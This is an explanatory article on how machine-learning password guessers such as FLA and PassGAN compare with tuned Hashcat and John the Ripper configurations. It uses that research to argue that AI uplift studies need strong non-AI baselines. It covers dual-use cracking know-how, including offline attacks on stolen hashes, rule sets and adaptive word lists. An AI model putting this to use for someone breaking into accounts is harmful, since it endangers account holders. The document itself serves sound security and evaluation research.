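# What machine learning password cracking teaches about measuring AI uplift against strong non-AI baselines

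## How password guessing is measured, and what uplift means

Password cracking means recovering passwords by systematic guessing. Criminals use it to get into accounts, and researchers use it to find weak passwords. The most popular cracking programs vary the entries in a word list according to written rules. In 2016 a group at Carnegie Mellon University published a neural network that guessed passwords. Starting in 2017 with a paper on a network called PassGAN, a series of papers reported that neural guessers beat the older programs. How believable those reports are depends on which settings the researchers chose for the older programs, how many guesses they allowed and how long they let the programs run.

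AI safety researchers face the same difficulty when they ask whether a language model helps people do harm. A model that can explain a dangerous procedure adds little if a search engine would have worked as well. Uplift is the usual name for what an AI system adds beyond other means. Measuring it requires a baseline, which is the result the same people or programs get without the AI.

### Offline guessing

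A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that turns any string into a fixed-length code and that nobody can practically reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the database gets only hashes, and has to find the passwords by hashing likely candidates and checking whether the results appear in the stolen file. *Fast, Lean, and Accurate* (Melicher, Ur and colleagues, 2016) calls this an offline attack.

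Guessing at a live login page is much harder than guessing offline, because the site can lock an account after a few wrong attempts. *On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey* (Yu, 2022) cites a million guesses as a reasonable upper limit on what a password must withstand online. Offline, only the attacker's computing power limits the number of guesses. Because people reuse passwords, attackers also try a recovered password on the same person's accounts at other sites.

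To compare guessing methods, researchers usually take passwords that have already leaked in readable form, set some aside as a test, and count how many of those appear in each method's list of guesses. They seldom need to attack hashes. Most of this work concerns what *MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for neural guessers, calls trawling: finding as many passwords in a set as possible, with no personal information about any one user.

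### The families of guesser

Rule-based tools start from a word list of dictionary entries and known passwords and apply written transformations to each entry, such as adding a digit at the end or turning "a" into "@". Hashcat and John the Ripper are the best known. A collection of transformations is called a rule set, and Hashcat ships with several, including a small one called Best64. These tools contain no statistical model of passwords, yet they guess quickly and fairly accurately. Experts often write special rules for the particular set of passwords they want to crack, as Melicher, Ur and colleagues (2017) explain in *Better Passwords through Science (and Neural Networks)*. Two people who both use Hashcat may therefore use very different methods. One may run it in its default configuration with a rule set it ships with, while a more skilled user may spend days fitting it to the task,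 producing what is called a tuned baseline.

Markov models predict each character of a password from the few characters before it. The model's builder counts, in a large set of leaked passwords, how often each character follows each short sequence. The best versions typically use the previous five characters. Using more can improve the guesses, but the model may then reproduce chance patterns in its training data.

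Probabilistic context-free grammars (PCFGs) separate a password's shape, such as six letters followed by two digits, from the pieces that fill it. The probability of a password is the probability of its shape multiplied by the probabilities of its pieces. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the training passwords have that shape, "monkey" makes up 1% of the six-letter pieces, and "12" makes up 2% of the digit pairs. Then "monkey12" has a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02, or one in 100,000.

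A neural network of the kind that Melicher and colleagues built also predicts one character at a time. To score the string "bad" it multiplies four predictions:

P(bad) = P(b) × P(a after b) × P(d after ba) × P(end after bad)

A Markov model does the same multiplication but takes its probabilities from a table of counts. A network computes them from millions of weights set during training, and can give sensible values to sequences that were rare or absent in the data. Other neural designs, such as PassGAN, produce whole passwords without assigning each an explicit probability.

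The order of the guesses matters as well as their content. Methods that assign probabilities to passwords can guess the most likely ones first. A rule-based tool works through its word list and rules in the order its operator chose, so a badly sorted list or rule set wastes early guesses on unlikely passwords.

### FLA, a guesser built for strength meters

The 2016 network, known as FLA from the initials of its paper's title, became a standard point of comparison for later neural guessers. Its main purpose was to estimate password strength. A website that advises people while they choose a password has to estimate how soon an attacker would guess it, within a fraction of a second and inside the browser, without sending the password anywhere. Existing methods were too large for this. In the paper's set-up, the PCFG took 4.7 gigabytes of disk space and the Markov model 1.1 gigabytes, while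 the full network took 60 megabytes and a smaller version compressed to well under 1 megabyte. In the 2017 article, Melicher and colleagues report that participants who used the finished strength meter made passwords 44% more resistant to guessing than those who had no meter.

FLA was the first neural password guesser to be tested extensively. Corrias and colleagues call it the first use of neural networks for password guessing, but the FLA paper mentions two earlier efforts. One was a proposal from about ten years earlier to use a network to sort passwords into weak and strong. The other was a then-recent blog post whose author had tried neural guessing with little tuning and doubted that it had "any practical relevance".

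The network did well in that testing against strong competing methods. These included Hashcat with Best64 and a second supplied rule set, and John the Ripper with a published rule set, all chosen because earlier work had found them effective on general passwords. They also included a Markov model and a PCFG in configurations that had done well before. On passwords of at least eight characters that had to mix uppercase and lowercase letters, digits and symbols, the network found 70% within 10<sup>15</sup> guesses, while the next best method found 57%. Its lead was widest for such stricter password policies and for very large numbers of guesses. In one case, when trained on the larger of two training sets, it did worse than the other methods on passwords leaked from the hosting company 000webhost.

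The conventional methods in this comparison were a competent baseline, but no expert wrote rules for these particular test sets. The researchers also counted a password as found as soon as any of the five methods reached it. This combination beat the network alone, partly because it had more guesses: five methods with a million guesses each can make up to five million together. Still, the result means the older tools found some passwords early that the network found late or never.

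### Match rates and guess budgets

The usual score is the match rate:

match rate = test passwords found ÷ passwords in the test set

If a test set contains ten different passwords and a method's guesses include four of them, the method has a match rate of 40%. A match rate means little without the guess budget, the number of guesses the method may make, because a program that listed every possible string would eventually score 100% on any test. The table gives invented results for three methods on the same ten passwords.

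| Guess budget | Rule-based tool, default configuration | Rule-based tool, tuned | Neural guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The neural guesser beats the default configuration at a thousand guesses but loses to the tuned tool. At a million guesses, it beats both. A paper that compared the neural guesser at a million guesses with the tuned tool at a thousand would report 70% against 40%, and most of that gap would come from the unequal budgets.

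Corrias and colleagues tested neural guessers at eleven budgets between one million and 500 million guesses. Match rates rose quickly at first, then flattened as the models used up the common passwords. Doubling a large budget therefore raises the match rate much less than doubling a small one, and a method can look strong or weak depending on how many guesses the experimenter allows.

The score also depends on whether the test set contains duplicates. If three of ten users chose "123456" and the other seven all chose different passwords, a single guess finds 30% of the accounts. Once duplicates are removed, eight passwords remain and the same guess finds 12.5%. The effect is large in practice. The leak from the gaming company RockYou, which many of these studies use, holds 32.6 million passwords, of which 14.3 million are distinct. Corrias and colleagues remove duplicates from the test set,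 then delete from the training data every password that also occurs in the test set. The test set is therefore held-out, so a model cannot score on it by repeating passwords it has memorised.

Two methods may need very different amounts of time to make the same number of guesses. Melicher and colleagues estimated that listing more than 10<sup>10</sup> guesses with their network would take about 16 days on one graphics card with unoptimised code, or roughly 7,000 guesses a second. In the same study, the rule-based tools ran to the end of their lists, between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> guesses. At the network's pace, 10<sup>13</sup> guesses would have taken one card some 44 years, so the network's score of 70% at 10<sup>15</sup> guesses is an estimate. The researchers drew at least a million random passwords from the model and used their probabilities to estimate how far down its ordered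 list each test password would be. This procedure is sound for a strength meter, which is meant to estimate how a very powerful attacker might fare, but it does not show that anyone with that graphics card could have recovered those passwords.

Slow guessing matters more when the hash is fast to compute. Some sites choose a hash function that is deliberately slow. Hashing then takes up most of the attacker's time, so a method that makes better guesses recovers more passwords even if it makes them slowly. With a fast hash, a slow guesser leaves the hardware idle, and a cruder tool may recover more passwords in the same hour. Corrias and colleagues found one neural model so slow at producing new guesses on some datasets that a single run could take weeks, and they changed its procedure before testing it.

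### Absolute capability and marginal uplift

A match rate for a neural guesser on its own is a measure of absolute capability: what someone can achieve with the AI, with no comparison made. Marginal uplift is a difference:

marginal uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with the best non-AI means)

where P is a probability, and the actor, the time and the money are the same on both sides. If success means finding a password drawn at random from the test set, the match rate is that probability. In the table above, at a million guesses, the neural guesser's absolute capability is 70%. Its uplift is 10 percentage points over the tuned tool. Subtracting the default configuration instead gives 40 points, and 30 of those measure how poorly someone set up the rule-based tool.

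For the same reason, the comparison should hold the actor constant. If an expert runs the network and a beginner runs Hashcat, the difference in results partly reflects the expert's skill. The "best" means should also be ones that this actor could really use. A beginner cannot write an expert's rules but can download rules that experts have published. Markov models and PCFGs count as non-AI here, although they too learn from data, because attackers had them before neural guessers arrived. An attacker who acquires a neural guesser still has Hashcat, so it is also useful to measure the combined gain, which is what the network adds when the attacker uses both.

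Uplift is closely related to marginal risk, a term used in the debate over AI models that anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the risk such models add relative to technologies that already existed. It found the available research insufficient to determine the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), studies that assess marginal risk are commonly called "uplift studies". The report also warns against relying on differences alone, because many small increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large risk. A baseline without any AI partly guards against this, because it does not rise each time a new model replaces the last.

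Definitions of uplift in the misuse literature compare what people can do with a model to what they can do without it, but they differ on the baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, defines uplift as the increase due to the model "relative to public tools alone" and asks evaluators to specify both the actor and the baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares what a determined user can do with the model to what open documents, search engines and commodity software already allow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials that compare people who have a model with people who have existing tools such as internet search. "Best non-AI means" is a stricter standard than any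 of these, because a person with only a search engine may fall far short of what conventional methods permit.

Other uses of the word "uplift" don't involve a comparison with conventional tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research institute RAND has applied it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI to the improvement of one model version over another. A new model could be much better than its predecessor and still offer an attacker nothing that Hashcat doesn't. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that uplift is not well defined and is therefore hard to measure.

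### What passwords can and cannot stand in for

Password guessing avoids much of that trouble. A guess either matches the test password or doesn't, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was nearly right or dangerous enough. The non-AI tools are mature, and experts have had years to learn what they can do. Other researchers can also rerun the experiments. Corrias and colleagues, for example, rebuilt six published neural guessers and tested them on eight leaked datasets under one procedure, which took more than 15,000 hours of computing. When a paper uses a weak baseline, someone can replace it and measure how much of the reported advantage remains.

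Password guessing is a weak analogy for the hardest parts of misuse evaluation. Guessing is one narrow step in an attack. The attacker must first obtain the hashes and later use the passwords, and a higher match rate on an old leak measures neither. Misuse evaluations study people or AI agents working through long tasks, where they make choices and may fail at any of several stages. Gupta and colleagues had specialists grade written plans, and specialists can disagree. Trial participants also differ in skill and in how well they use the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues note that large human studies can take months to plan and run, while the models change from week to week. But they also found that red-team reports, which record attempts to draw harmful output from a model, rarely measure what a motivated person could do with conventional tools. Password research offers the closest parallel for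 this missing comparison, because its conventional tool is a program that anyone can rerun with better settings.

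## How far default settings fall short of expert use: studies from 2015 and 2021

Much academic work on password strength assumes that researchers' cracking programs guess about as well as real attackers do. The Carnegie Mellon group tested this assumption a year before it published FLA. In *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*, Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015) hired professional crackers to attack a collection of passwords. The researchers attacked the same passwords with four automated methods, varying the settings to see how much the scores changed.

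### The passwords and the guessers

The study used 13,345 passwords. People recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, had created them for earlier research. Leaked passwords would have been easier to get, but professional crackers already know the big leaks, and no major leak contained passwords made under strict policies. Most of the analysis concerns four sets:

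| Set | What the policy required | Passwords | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | At least 8 characters | 3,062 | 9.6 |
| Complex | At least 8 characters, with lowercase and uppercase letters, digits and symbols, and no match to a cracking word list once digits and symbols are removed | 3,000 | 10.7 |
| LongBasic | At least 16 characters | 2,054 | 18.1 |
| LongComplex | At least 12 characters of three or more types | 990 | 13.8 |

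The remaining 4,239 passwords, also made under a Complex policy, went into a separate experiment with the professionals.

People may choose passwords differently when they protect nothing the person cares about. To check, the researchers ran the automated methods on 15,000 passwords from the RockYou leak and 15,000 from a Yahoo leak, and got much the same curves as for the Basic set. They had no leaked passwords to check the other three sets against.

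The automated methods were Hashcat, John the Ripper, a PCFG and a Markov model. All four used the same 19.4 million leaked passwords and dictionary words. John the Ripper ran the 23 rules it ships with, followed by 5,146 rules published for a 2010 cracking contest. Hashcat has no official default rule set, though researchers often use Best64 as one. For the main comparison, Hashcat ran the contest rules and 1.4 million rules that a password researcher at the security company MWR InfoSecurity used in his own work and shared for the study. Ur and colleagues considered this Hashcat setup a typical expert configuration.

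The professionals came from KoreLogic, a firm that recovers passwords for large companies and runs the cracking contest at the DEF CON hacker conference. Its analysts also used John the Ripper and Hashcat, but with private word lists and rules that they had refined over ten years. For each set, an analyst wrote additional rules before the attack and more after 10<sup>13</sup> guesses, after seeing which passwords had been cracked. The analysts had little experience with very long passwords because companies rarely require them, so they were allowed to study half of each long set in plaintext and were tested on the other half. The researchers did not ask KoreLogic to attack the Basic set, because the programs could already crack most of it.

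The number of guesses varied widely. KoreLogic made more than 10<sup>14</sup> per set. Hashcat and John the Ripper each made more than 10<sup>13</sup> on the Basic set, and the PCFG made 10<sup>14</sup> on every set except Complex, where it stopped at 10<sup>12</sup>. The Markov model made about 10<sup>10</sup> on Basic and only 50 million valid guesses on Complex. Most of this variation comes from how much computation each method needs per guess. In three days, Hashcat produced 10<sup>15</sup> guesses on a graphics card worth about $500, while the Markov model produced 10<sup>10</sup> on a server worth about $10,000. The researchers therefore compared the methods directly only at equal numbers of guesses.

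### What better settings changed

Hashcat guessed about 2% of the Complex passwords with Best64 and 30% with the expert rules and the same word list. John the Ripper guessed under 3% with its stock rules and 29% with the contest rules added. A new method that guessed 10% of these passwords would have found more than three times as many as either program in its default configuration, but only about a third as many as either program with the better rules.

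The default rules fell short because they produced too few guesses. Best64 was the most efficient per guess of the four rule sets that Ur and colleagues tried in Hashcat, but with that word list it yields only about 10<sup>9</sup> guesses. John the Ripper's stock rules produced fewer than 100,000 guesses that met the Complex policy. The expert rules kept producing guesses into the trillions, and the extra matches came late. At 10<sup>9</sup> guesses, Hashcat had found under 3% of the Complex passwords even with the expert rules.

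The gap between 2% and 30% therefore comes mostly from a difference in the number of guesses allowed. This matters when Best64 is used as a baseline, as it later was in the PassGAN paper. Best64 can represent Hashcat reasonably well if only a small number of guesses is allowed. With a larger limit, Hashcat runs out of Best64 guesses while the rival method continues, although a larger rule set would have kept Hashcat going.

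Settings mattered less for the Basic and LongBasic sets. The statistical methods also depended on their settings. A newer version of the PCFG consistently beat a reconstruction of the 2009 original, and adding training passwords created under the same policy as the test set improved the PCFG on three of the four sets, most on LongBasic.

Earlier studies had ranked Markov models well above PCFGs, and PCFGs well above John the Ripper. When Ur and colleagues configured all three carefully, the three performed about equally on Basic passwords. So at least part of the old ranking probably reflected how much care each team had put into each method. Ur and colleagues cite eight earlier studies that relied on unoptimised settings, and call this understandable because each method takes a lot of time and computing to set up and run.

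### Professionals against the programs

KoreLogic guessed 44% of the Complex passwords and 33% of both LongBasic and LongComplex, more than any single automated method. Hashcat with expert rules, for example, guessed about 30%, a little over 20% and about 20%, respectively. Some of the difference comes from KoreLogic making more guesses.

On LongComplex passwords, the professionals trailed all four programs until past 10<sup>13</sup> guesses, even though they had studied half of that set beforehand. On LongBasic, the programs led for the first million guesses. At 10<sup>13</sup> guesses, an analyst wrote new rules, and the professionals' score jumped on all three sets. Hashcat was still finding passwords then but had no comparable jump. A comparison that stopped at 10<sup>12</sup> guesses would have missed most of what the professionals could do.

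To find out where the advantage came from, Ur and colleagues had KoreLogic attack the separate set of 4,239 passwords in four trials with different handicaps:

| Trial | Word list | Rules | New rules during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers' own | Any | No |
| 2 | Any | Contest rules from 2010 only | No |
| 3 | Any | Any | No |
| 4 | Any | Any | Yes, after 10<sup>14</sup> guesses |

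The firm's private rules mattered far more than its private word lists, and the rules the analyst wrote during the attack made another large difference. So giving a beginner a better word list would close only a small part of the gap.

The four programs together came close to matching the professionals, although no single program matched them. The researchers gave each password the lowest guess number that any of the four methods needed to find it, and called this Min<sub>auto</sub>. For example, if one method finds a password on its millionth guess, another on its billionth, and the other two never find it, the password's Min<sub>auto</sub> is one million. By this measure, the programs found over 40% of the Complex passwords within 10<sup>13</sup> guesses. Up to roughly that many guesses, the professionals never did substantially better than Min<sub>auto</sub> and often did worse.

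The combination's larger total number of guesses can't explain the whole improvement. Min<sub>auto</sub> reached 30% of the Complex set at just under 10<sup>11</sup> guesses, while John the Ripper alone needed almost ten times as many and Hashcat more than a hundred times as many.

Most of the benefit comes from the methods finding different passwords. Of the Basic passwords that Hashcat, John the Ripper or the PCFG found, about three-quarters were found by all three. For LongBasic passwords, the share was only 6%. In each of the three harder sets, 28% of the passwords found were found by just one method.

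### The same password, weak or strong

Despite these disagreements, a researcher who wants to know whether one policy produces stronger passwords than another can probably rely on any one well-configured method. Basic passwords were easy to guess with all four methods. After trillions of guesses, LongComplex passwords proved harder than Complex ones for Hashcat, John the Ripper and the PCFG, and KoreLogic's results agree.

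Even this kind of conclusion can be wrong when it is based on default settings. Someone who tested the Complex set with John the Ripper's stock rules would have reported that more than 97% of the passwords were not guessed, but the professionals guessed 44% of the same set.

Conclusions about what makes a password strong depended heavily on the choice of tool, even with good settings. For example, websites often ask users to mix types of characters. Among Basic passwords, the Markov model guessed 63% of those with one type of character and 52% of those with two, which suggests that the advice works. John the Ripper guessed 72% and 70%, so the second type hardly mattered. The PCFG guessed 78% and 86%, which, taken alone, would suggest that the advice makes passwords weaker.

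Of the passwords that John the Ripper, the PCFG or both guessed, 51% had guess numbers that differed by more than a factor of ten between the two methods. John the Ripper guessed "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st try against the Complex set, and the PCFG never guessed it. A PCFG divides a password wherever the type of character changes, so it splits this one into "P", "@", "ssw", "0", "rd" and "!" and loses the word "password". The PCFG guessed "12345678password" after 130,555 tries, and John the Ripper never did.

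A strength meter built on the wrong method could therefore rate a very weak password as excellent. Ur and colleagues recommend Min<sub>auto</sub> for such judgements, since it counts a password as weak if any of the methods finds it quickly.

### Automating the expert's choices

Much of the expert's skill in the 2015 study went into choosing rules, ordering them and fitting them to the target. Later researchers tried to automate this. In 2019 Liu, Nakanishi and colleagues, in *Reasoning Analytically About Password-Cracking Software*, used leaked passwords to calculate how many matches each rule produces per guess, then sorted the rules by that rate. The method counts matches without using a neural network. It can improve on a rule set's original order, and the same data can reveal useful words and rules missing from an attack.

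The team also made strong configurations much easier to study. Listing every guess from one large word list and rule set would have taken about three petabytes of storage and more than two years. Their method needed about ten gigabytes and less than a day of preparation, after which it could estimate in under a second when the attack would reach a given password. Rule-based tools are worth studying because, as Liu and colleagues note, real attackers seldom use probabilistic models.

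In *Reducing Bias in Modeling Real-world Password Strength via Deep Learning*, presented at USENIX Security in 2021, Pasquini, Cianfriglia and colleagues (2020) used a neural network. They started from the 2015 findings. Experts refine their word lists and rules together over years, while most researchers use off-the-shelf ones, so their studies make passwords look stronger than they are.

They trace part of the problem to the way the tools apply rules. Hashcat applies every rule to every word, but people change different words in different ways. Someone may add digits to a name or repeat a short word, but would seldom repeat a long one. The researchers ran Best64 on four word lists taken from RockYou, including one made up of digits and one of ten-character passwords. Rules that found many passwords with one list found very few with another.

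Pasquini and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which rules suit which words, and let the program skip the rest. In tests with a supplied set of 3,120 rules, the program typically applied only 10 to 15% of them to a given word, and the number of passwords found hardly changed. With a thousand words, the standard attack would make 3.12 million guesses and the selective one between about 310,000 and 470,000. They conclude that roughly 90% of the guesses in a standard attack are wasted.

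That finding applies to supplied rule sets. An expert's rules, already fitted to a word list, would presumably waste fewer guesses, but the researchers had no such configuration to test. Skipping rules also finds no new passwords, because the selective attack makes a subset of the standard attack's guesses. It only saves guesses, which helps most when the hash is slow. With a fast hash, it may not save any time. The network has to score every pairing of word and rule before the program can skip any, and on one graphics card it scored at most about 130 million pairings a second. Hashcat, on the six older cards that Ur and colleagues used, tried about ten billion guesses a second against a fast hash. The comparison is rough, because the hardware differs and nobody had optimised the network for speed, but it suggests that trying all the guesses could take less time than picking out the good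 ones. In the paper's own benchmark, the full system ran only 25% slower than Hashcat, but the benchmark used an old version of Hashcat running on an ordinary processor.

The full system also adapts its word list to the passwords it has found so far, much as KoreLogic's analysts adapted their rules. In one test the researchers began with a small word list, 184,389 passwords from a website about the forum software phpBB, and attacked a leak of 8.4 million from the video service Animoto. The standard attack found about 15% of the passwords and the adaptive one about 80%. This gain was much larger than any saving from the network, and it involved no machine learning, since the researchers had switched off the rule-choosing network for that test. They suspect that professionals have long done the same. Anyone who compared only the complete system with standard Hashcat would have credited the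 neural network with an improvement that came mostly from simple programming.

Pasquini and colleagues also compared their system with FLA on three leaks. Its results were close to FLA's, and better on two of the three. However, they ran FLA and a PCFG with the published software's default settings, so they may have underrated both in the same way they say others underrate Hashcat.

### When the baseline contains machine learning

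The comparisons so far have been between a neural network that generates guesses and a program that applies human-written rules, so it was easy to tell which side was the AI. The system built by Pasquini and colleagues is harder to classify because it is a rule-based tool with a neural network inside it.

Machine learning can also be used before the attack starts. In *Beyond the dictionary attack*, Hranický, Šírová and Rucký (2025) used it to write new rules from a sample of passwords. Ordinary Hashcat can then run these rules without AI. On two test sets, their best rules did better than every popular public rule set they tried except OneRuleToRuleThemStill. That set was ahead mainly when the attack used between 800 and 3,200 rules. With 6,400 rules or more, the two were less than one percentage point apart. PassGAN did poorly in the same experiments, so the best use of machine learning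 here was to improve the conventional tool.

Older rule sets are not purely human work either. Hashcat ships with one called generated2, which holds about 65,000 rules. Its author generated hundreds of millions of rules at random and tested them for six months on a cluster of 42 graphics processors, a process few people would call AI.

The size of the uplift can depend on whether the baseline includes AI-assisted tools. Suppose, with invented figures, that at the same guess budget Hashcat with expert rules guesses 30% of the passwords in a test set, Hashcat with rules chosen by a neural network guesses 34%, and a new neural guesser guesses 36%. The new guesser's uplift is 6 percentage points over the 30% baseline, which measures what AI of any kind adds, and 2 points over the 34% baseline, which measures what this guesser adds to the tools attackers already have. Both figures are correct,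 but readers can't tell which one a report gives if the comparison is described only as "AI against conventional tools". Unlike the 30% baseline, the 34% baseline rises whenever someone improves the AI-assisted tool.

The difficulty is smaller when researchers test one component and hold everything else equal. Pasquini and colleagues ran the same rules on the same word lists with and without their network. This comparison isolates the combined gain, whether or not one calls the whole system "AI".

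### Whether anyone can reproduce expert tuning

A practical objection to asking for a tuned baseline is that it is hard to reproduce. Pasquini and colleagues write that tuning requires an expertise "that cannot be easily replicated". Nobody outside KoreLogic can repeat what its analysts did in 2015, because their word lists and rules are private. An analyst also wrote some of the rules during the attack, using judgement that the researchers could not record, and another analyst might have written different ones. The study involved only one firm. A default configuration may be weak, but anyone can rerun it and get the same score.

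Ur and colleagues make the good point in reply that Min<sub>auto</sub> comes close to the professionals without any human judgement during the attack. They also set up the Password Guessability Service, which runs the group's well-configured tools against passwords that researchers submit. Melicher and colleagues report that more than 30 universities were using it by 2017. Through the service, a laboratory with no cracking expert of its own could get a strong baseline that others could check.

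Parish, Cushing and colleagues (2020), a separate group, also found support for combining methods. In *Password Guessers Under a Microscope*, they compared six guessers on six leaked datasets. Different guessers often produced quite different passwords even after training on the same data, and combinations of guessers that needed little computation did as well as more demanding ones while running faster. None of the six was a rule-based tool working from a word list, so the study supports combining methods in general more than the particular combination from 2015.

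The reply has limits. Min<sub>auto</sub> is automated only in the sense that nobody intervenes once the programs are running. Most of Hashcat's rules came from an expert at MWR InfoSecurity, and KoreLogic had published the contest rules, so some of the agreement between the programs and KoreLogic's analysts may come from the programs using KoreLogic's own earlier work. Four programs in their default configurations would not have come nearly as close. The match is also in total scores and not in individual passwords, since the professionals and the programs each found some that the other missed. It holds only up to about 10<sup>13</sup> guesses, when the analyst's new rules began to help.

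Even so, I would not take the objection as a reason to fall back on defaults.

Researchers learn little about attackers who can reach 44% from a reproducible score of 2%. The combined programs got above 40% with tools other researchers can rerun.

Pasquini and colleagues offer their own system as another substitute for the expert, but they did not test it against professionals. They split a password leak in half and used the first half as the word list for attacking the second, which gives an attacker a nearly ideal start. They then attacked the second half using their system and an unrelated word list, RockYou. On passwords from the genealogy site MyHeritage, the system found about as many as the list from the same leak did. On passwords from the Chinese video service Youku, it found fewer because RockYou contains few Chinese passwords. A professional would probably have started with a different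 word list.

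## PassGAN against Hashcat, 2017 to 2019

Best64 was also the strongest rule set in the experiments that made neural password guessing widely known. In *PassGAN*, Hitaj, Gasti and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on leaked passwords and counted how many other leaked passwords it could guess. They presented a heavily revised version of the paper at ACNS, an applied cryptography conference, in 2019. According to the 2019 abstract, Hashcat and PassGAN together matched 51 to 73% more passwords than Hashcat alone.

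That figure is calculated correctly, but its Hashcat result comes from the Best64 rule set, which ran out after about 360 million different guesses, while PassGAN made about seven billion. The tables in the two versions contain enough detail to redo the comparison with nearly equal numbers of guesses.

### How PassGAN makes guesses

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into outputs, in this case strings of up to ten characters. The discriminator receives some of these strings along with real leaked passwords and classifies each as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify them more accurately and the generator to produce strings that the discriminator more often classifies as real. If training goes well, the generator's strings come to resemble real passwords. The researchers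 then set the discriminator aside and use the generator's strings as guesses.

Hitaj and colleagues took a published GAN design for text and kept many of its default settings. They trained it for 199,000 rounds, after which further training brought few extra matches. They did all of this on one workstation with a consumer graphics card. They called the approach "revolutionary" because nobody had to write rules or study the passwords beforehand.

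PassGAN's generator draws passwords at random, so it produces the common ones over and over. In the 2019 experiments, 50 billion draws yielded about 7 billion different strings, so 86% of the draws were repeats. PassGAN also gives no probabilities, so its user can't sort the guesses by likelihood. Frequent passwords tend to turn up early, but the generator reproduced the frequencies of rarer passwords less accurately.

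In *Improving Password Guessing via Representation Learning* (2019), Pasquini, Gangwal and colleagues consider this lack of ranking intrinsic to the model. They write that this might make GANs undesirable for ordinary trawling attacks, and that PassGAN needs up to ten times as many guesses as its competitors to find the same number of passwords. One of them, Giuseppe Ateniese, had also worked on PassGAN.

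### The passwords and the competitors

The team kept the 29.6 million passwords in the RockYou leak that had ten characters or fewer, about nine-tenths of the total. It used four-fifths of these, containing 9.9 million distinct passwords, as training data. Removing duplicates and passwords that also occurred in the training data reduced the remaining fifth to a held-out set of 1,978,367. A second test set contained 40,593,536 distinct passwords from a LinkedIn leak, also no longer than ten characters and absent from the training data. The team used it to test whether a network trained on one site's passwords could guess those from another site.

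Every competitor in the 2019 version used the same RockYou training passwords. Hashcat and John the Ripper used them as a word list, with the most frequent first, while a Markov model, a PCFG and FLA were trained on them. No method had better data than another, which removes one common source of unfairness.

The settings were less even. In 2017, Hitaj and colleagues said they chose their rule sets because other researchers commonly used them and because the rules' makers had improved them over the years on leaks including RockYou and LinkedIn. They took these sets to represent the best that hand-written rules could do. But Best64 turned each training password into only about 76 guesses, or 754 million in all. About 362 million remained after the team removed repeats and strings longer than ten characters. The 5,146 contest rules that Ur and colleagues used in 2015 would have turned the same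 word list into about 50 billion guesses, counting repeats.

Two other rule sets, Hashcat's gen2 and the SpiderLabs rules for John the Ripper, produced more guesses than the team wanted to use, so it drew a random sample of one billion from each. Random sampling discards any benefit from the order of the guesses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule set produces ten billion different guesses that include 40% of the test passwords. A random one billion of them would include about 4% of the test passwords, while the first one billion of a well-sorted list might include 25%.

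John the Ripper's results show how much such choices can matter. In the 2017 version of the paper, it found 8.2% of the RockYou set with 529 million guesses. PassGAN found 17.3% with the same number, and the abstract reported that it had beaten John the Ripper by a factor of two. In the 2019 version, John the Ripper found 23.3% with a billion guesses from rules of the same name, and PassGAN needed 1.4 billion to match that. PassGAN fell behind mainly because John the Ripper's score had nearly tripled. The later sample was about twice as large, and the team restricted it to strings of ten characters or fewer, which may explain much of the rise.

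The statistical competitors were also weaker than they could have been. The Markov model was a 3-gram model in its standard configuration, which considers fewer preceding characters than the five that the best versions use. The team limited FLA to passwords with an estimated probability of at least 10<sup>-10</sup>, which left it with about 750 million guesses.

### The comparison with equal guesses

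The main measure in the 2019 paper is how many guesses PassGAN needs to find as many passwords as each competitor. The table lists these counts for RockYou, along with ratios calculated from the paper's figures for both test sets. The table counts only unique guesses.

| Competitor | Its guesses | RockYou passwords found | PassGAN guesses needed to do as well | Ratio, RockYou | Ratio, LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
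| John the Ripper, SpiderLabs (sample) | 1 billion | 23.3% | 1.4 billion | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| PCFG | 1 billion | 24.6% | 2.1 billion | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Markov model | 0.49 billion | 26.9% | 2.5 billion | 5 | 3.2 |
| Hashcat, gen2 (sample) | 1 billion | 30.2% | 4.8 billion | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Hashcat, Best64 | 0.36 billion | 31.8% | 5.06 billion | 14 | 10 |
| FLA | 0.75 billion | 33.0% | 6 billion | 8 | 8 |

Hitaj and colleagues write that PassGAN needed a number of guesses "within one order of magnitude of each of the other tools". On RockYou this holds for five of the six tools. The exception is Best64, where the ratio is 14, and this comparison matters most because the headline result depends on it. That ratio excludes PassGAN's repeated guesses. To get 5.06 billion different strings, PassGAN had to generate more than 30 billion, about 40 times Best64's entire output, including Best64's repeats.

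Another table in the 2019 paper gives PassGAN's results at smaller numbers of guesses, one of which is close to the number Best64 made. With 356 million different guesses, PassGAN found 15.1% of the passwords in the RockYou set, less than half of the 31.8% that Best64 found with 362 million.

The 2017 version explicitly compared the two tools at an equal number of guesses. With 441,357,719 different guesses each, PassGAN found 14.5% of the RockYou set and Best64 found 31.8%. On LinkedIn, they found 8.0% and 17.7%. The abstract called PassGAN competitive with Hashcat's rules, and the conclusion acknowledged that both Best64 and gen2 had outperformed it. By 2019, the abstract described PassGAN as able to surpass rule-based tools. Best64's score on RockYou had risen by one password, from 630,067 to 630,068, while PassGAN's had nearly doubled, from 342,439 to 676,439, with about 13 times as many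 different guesses.

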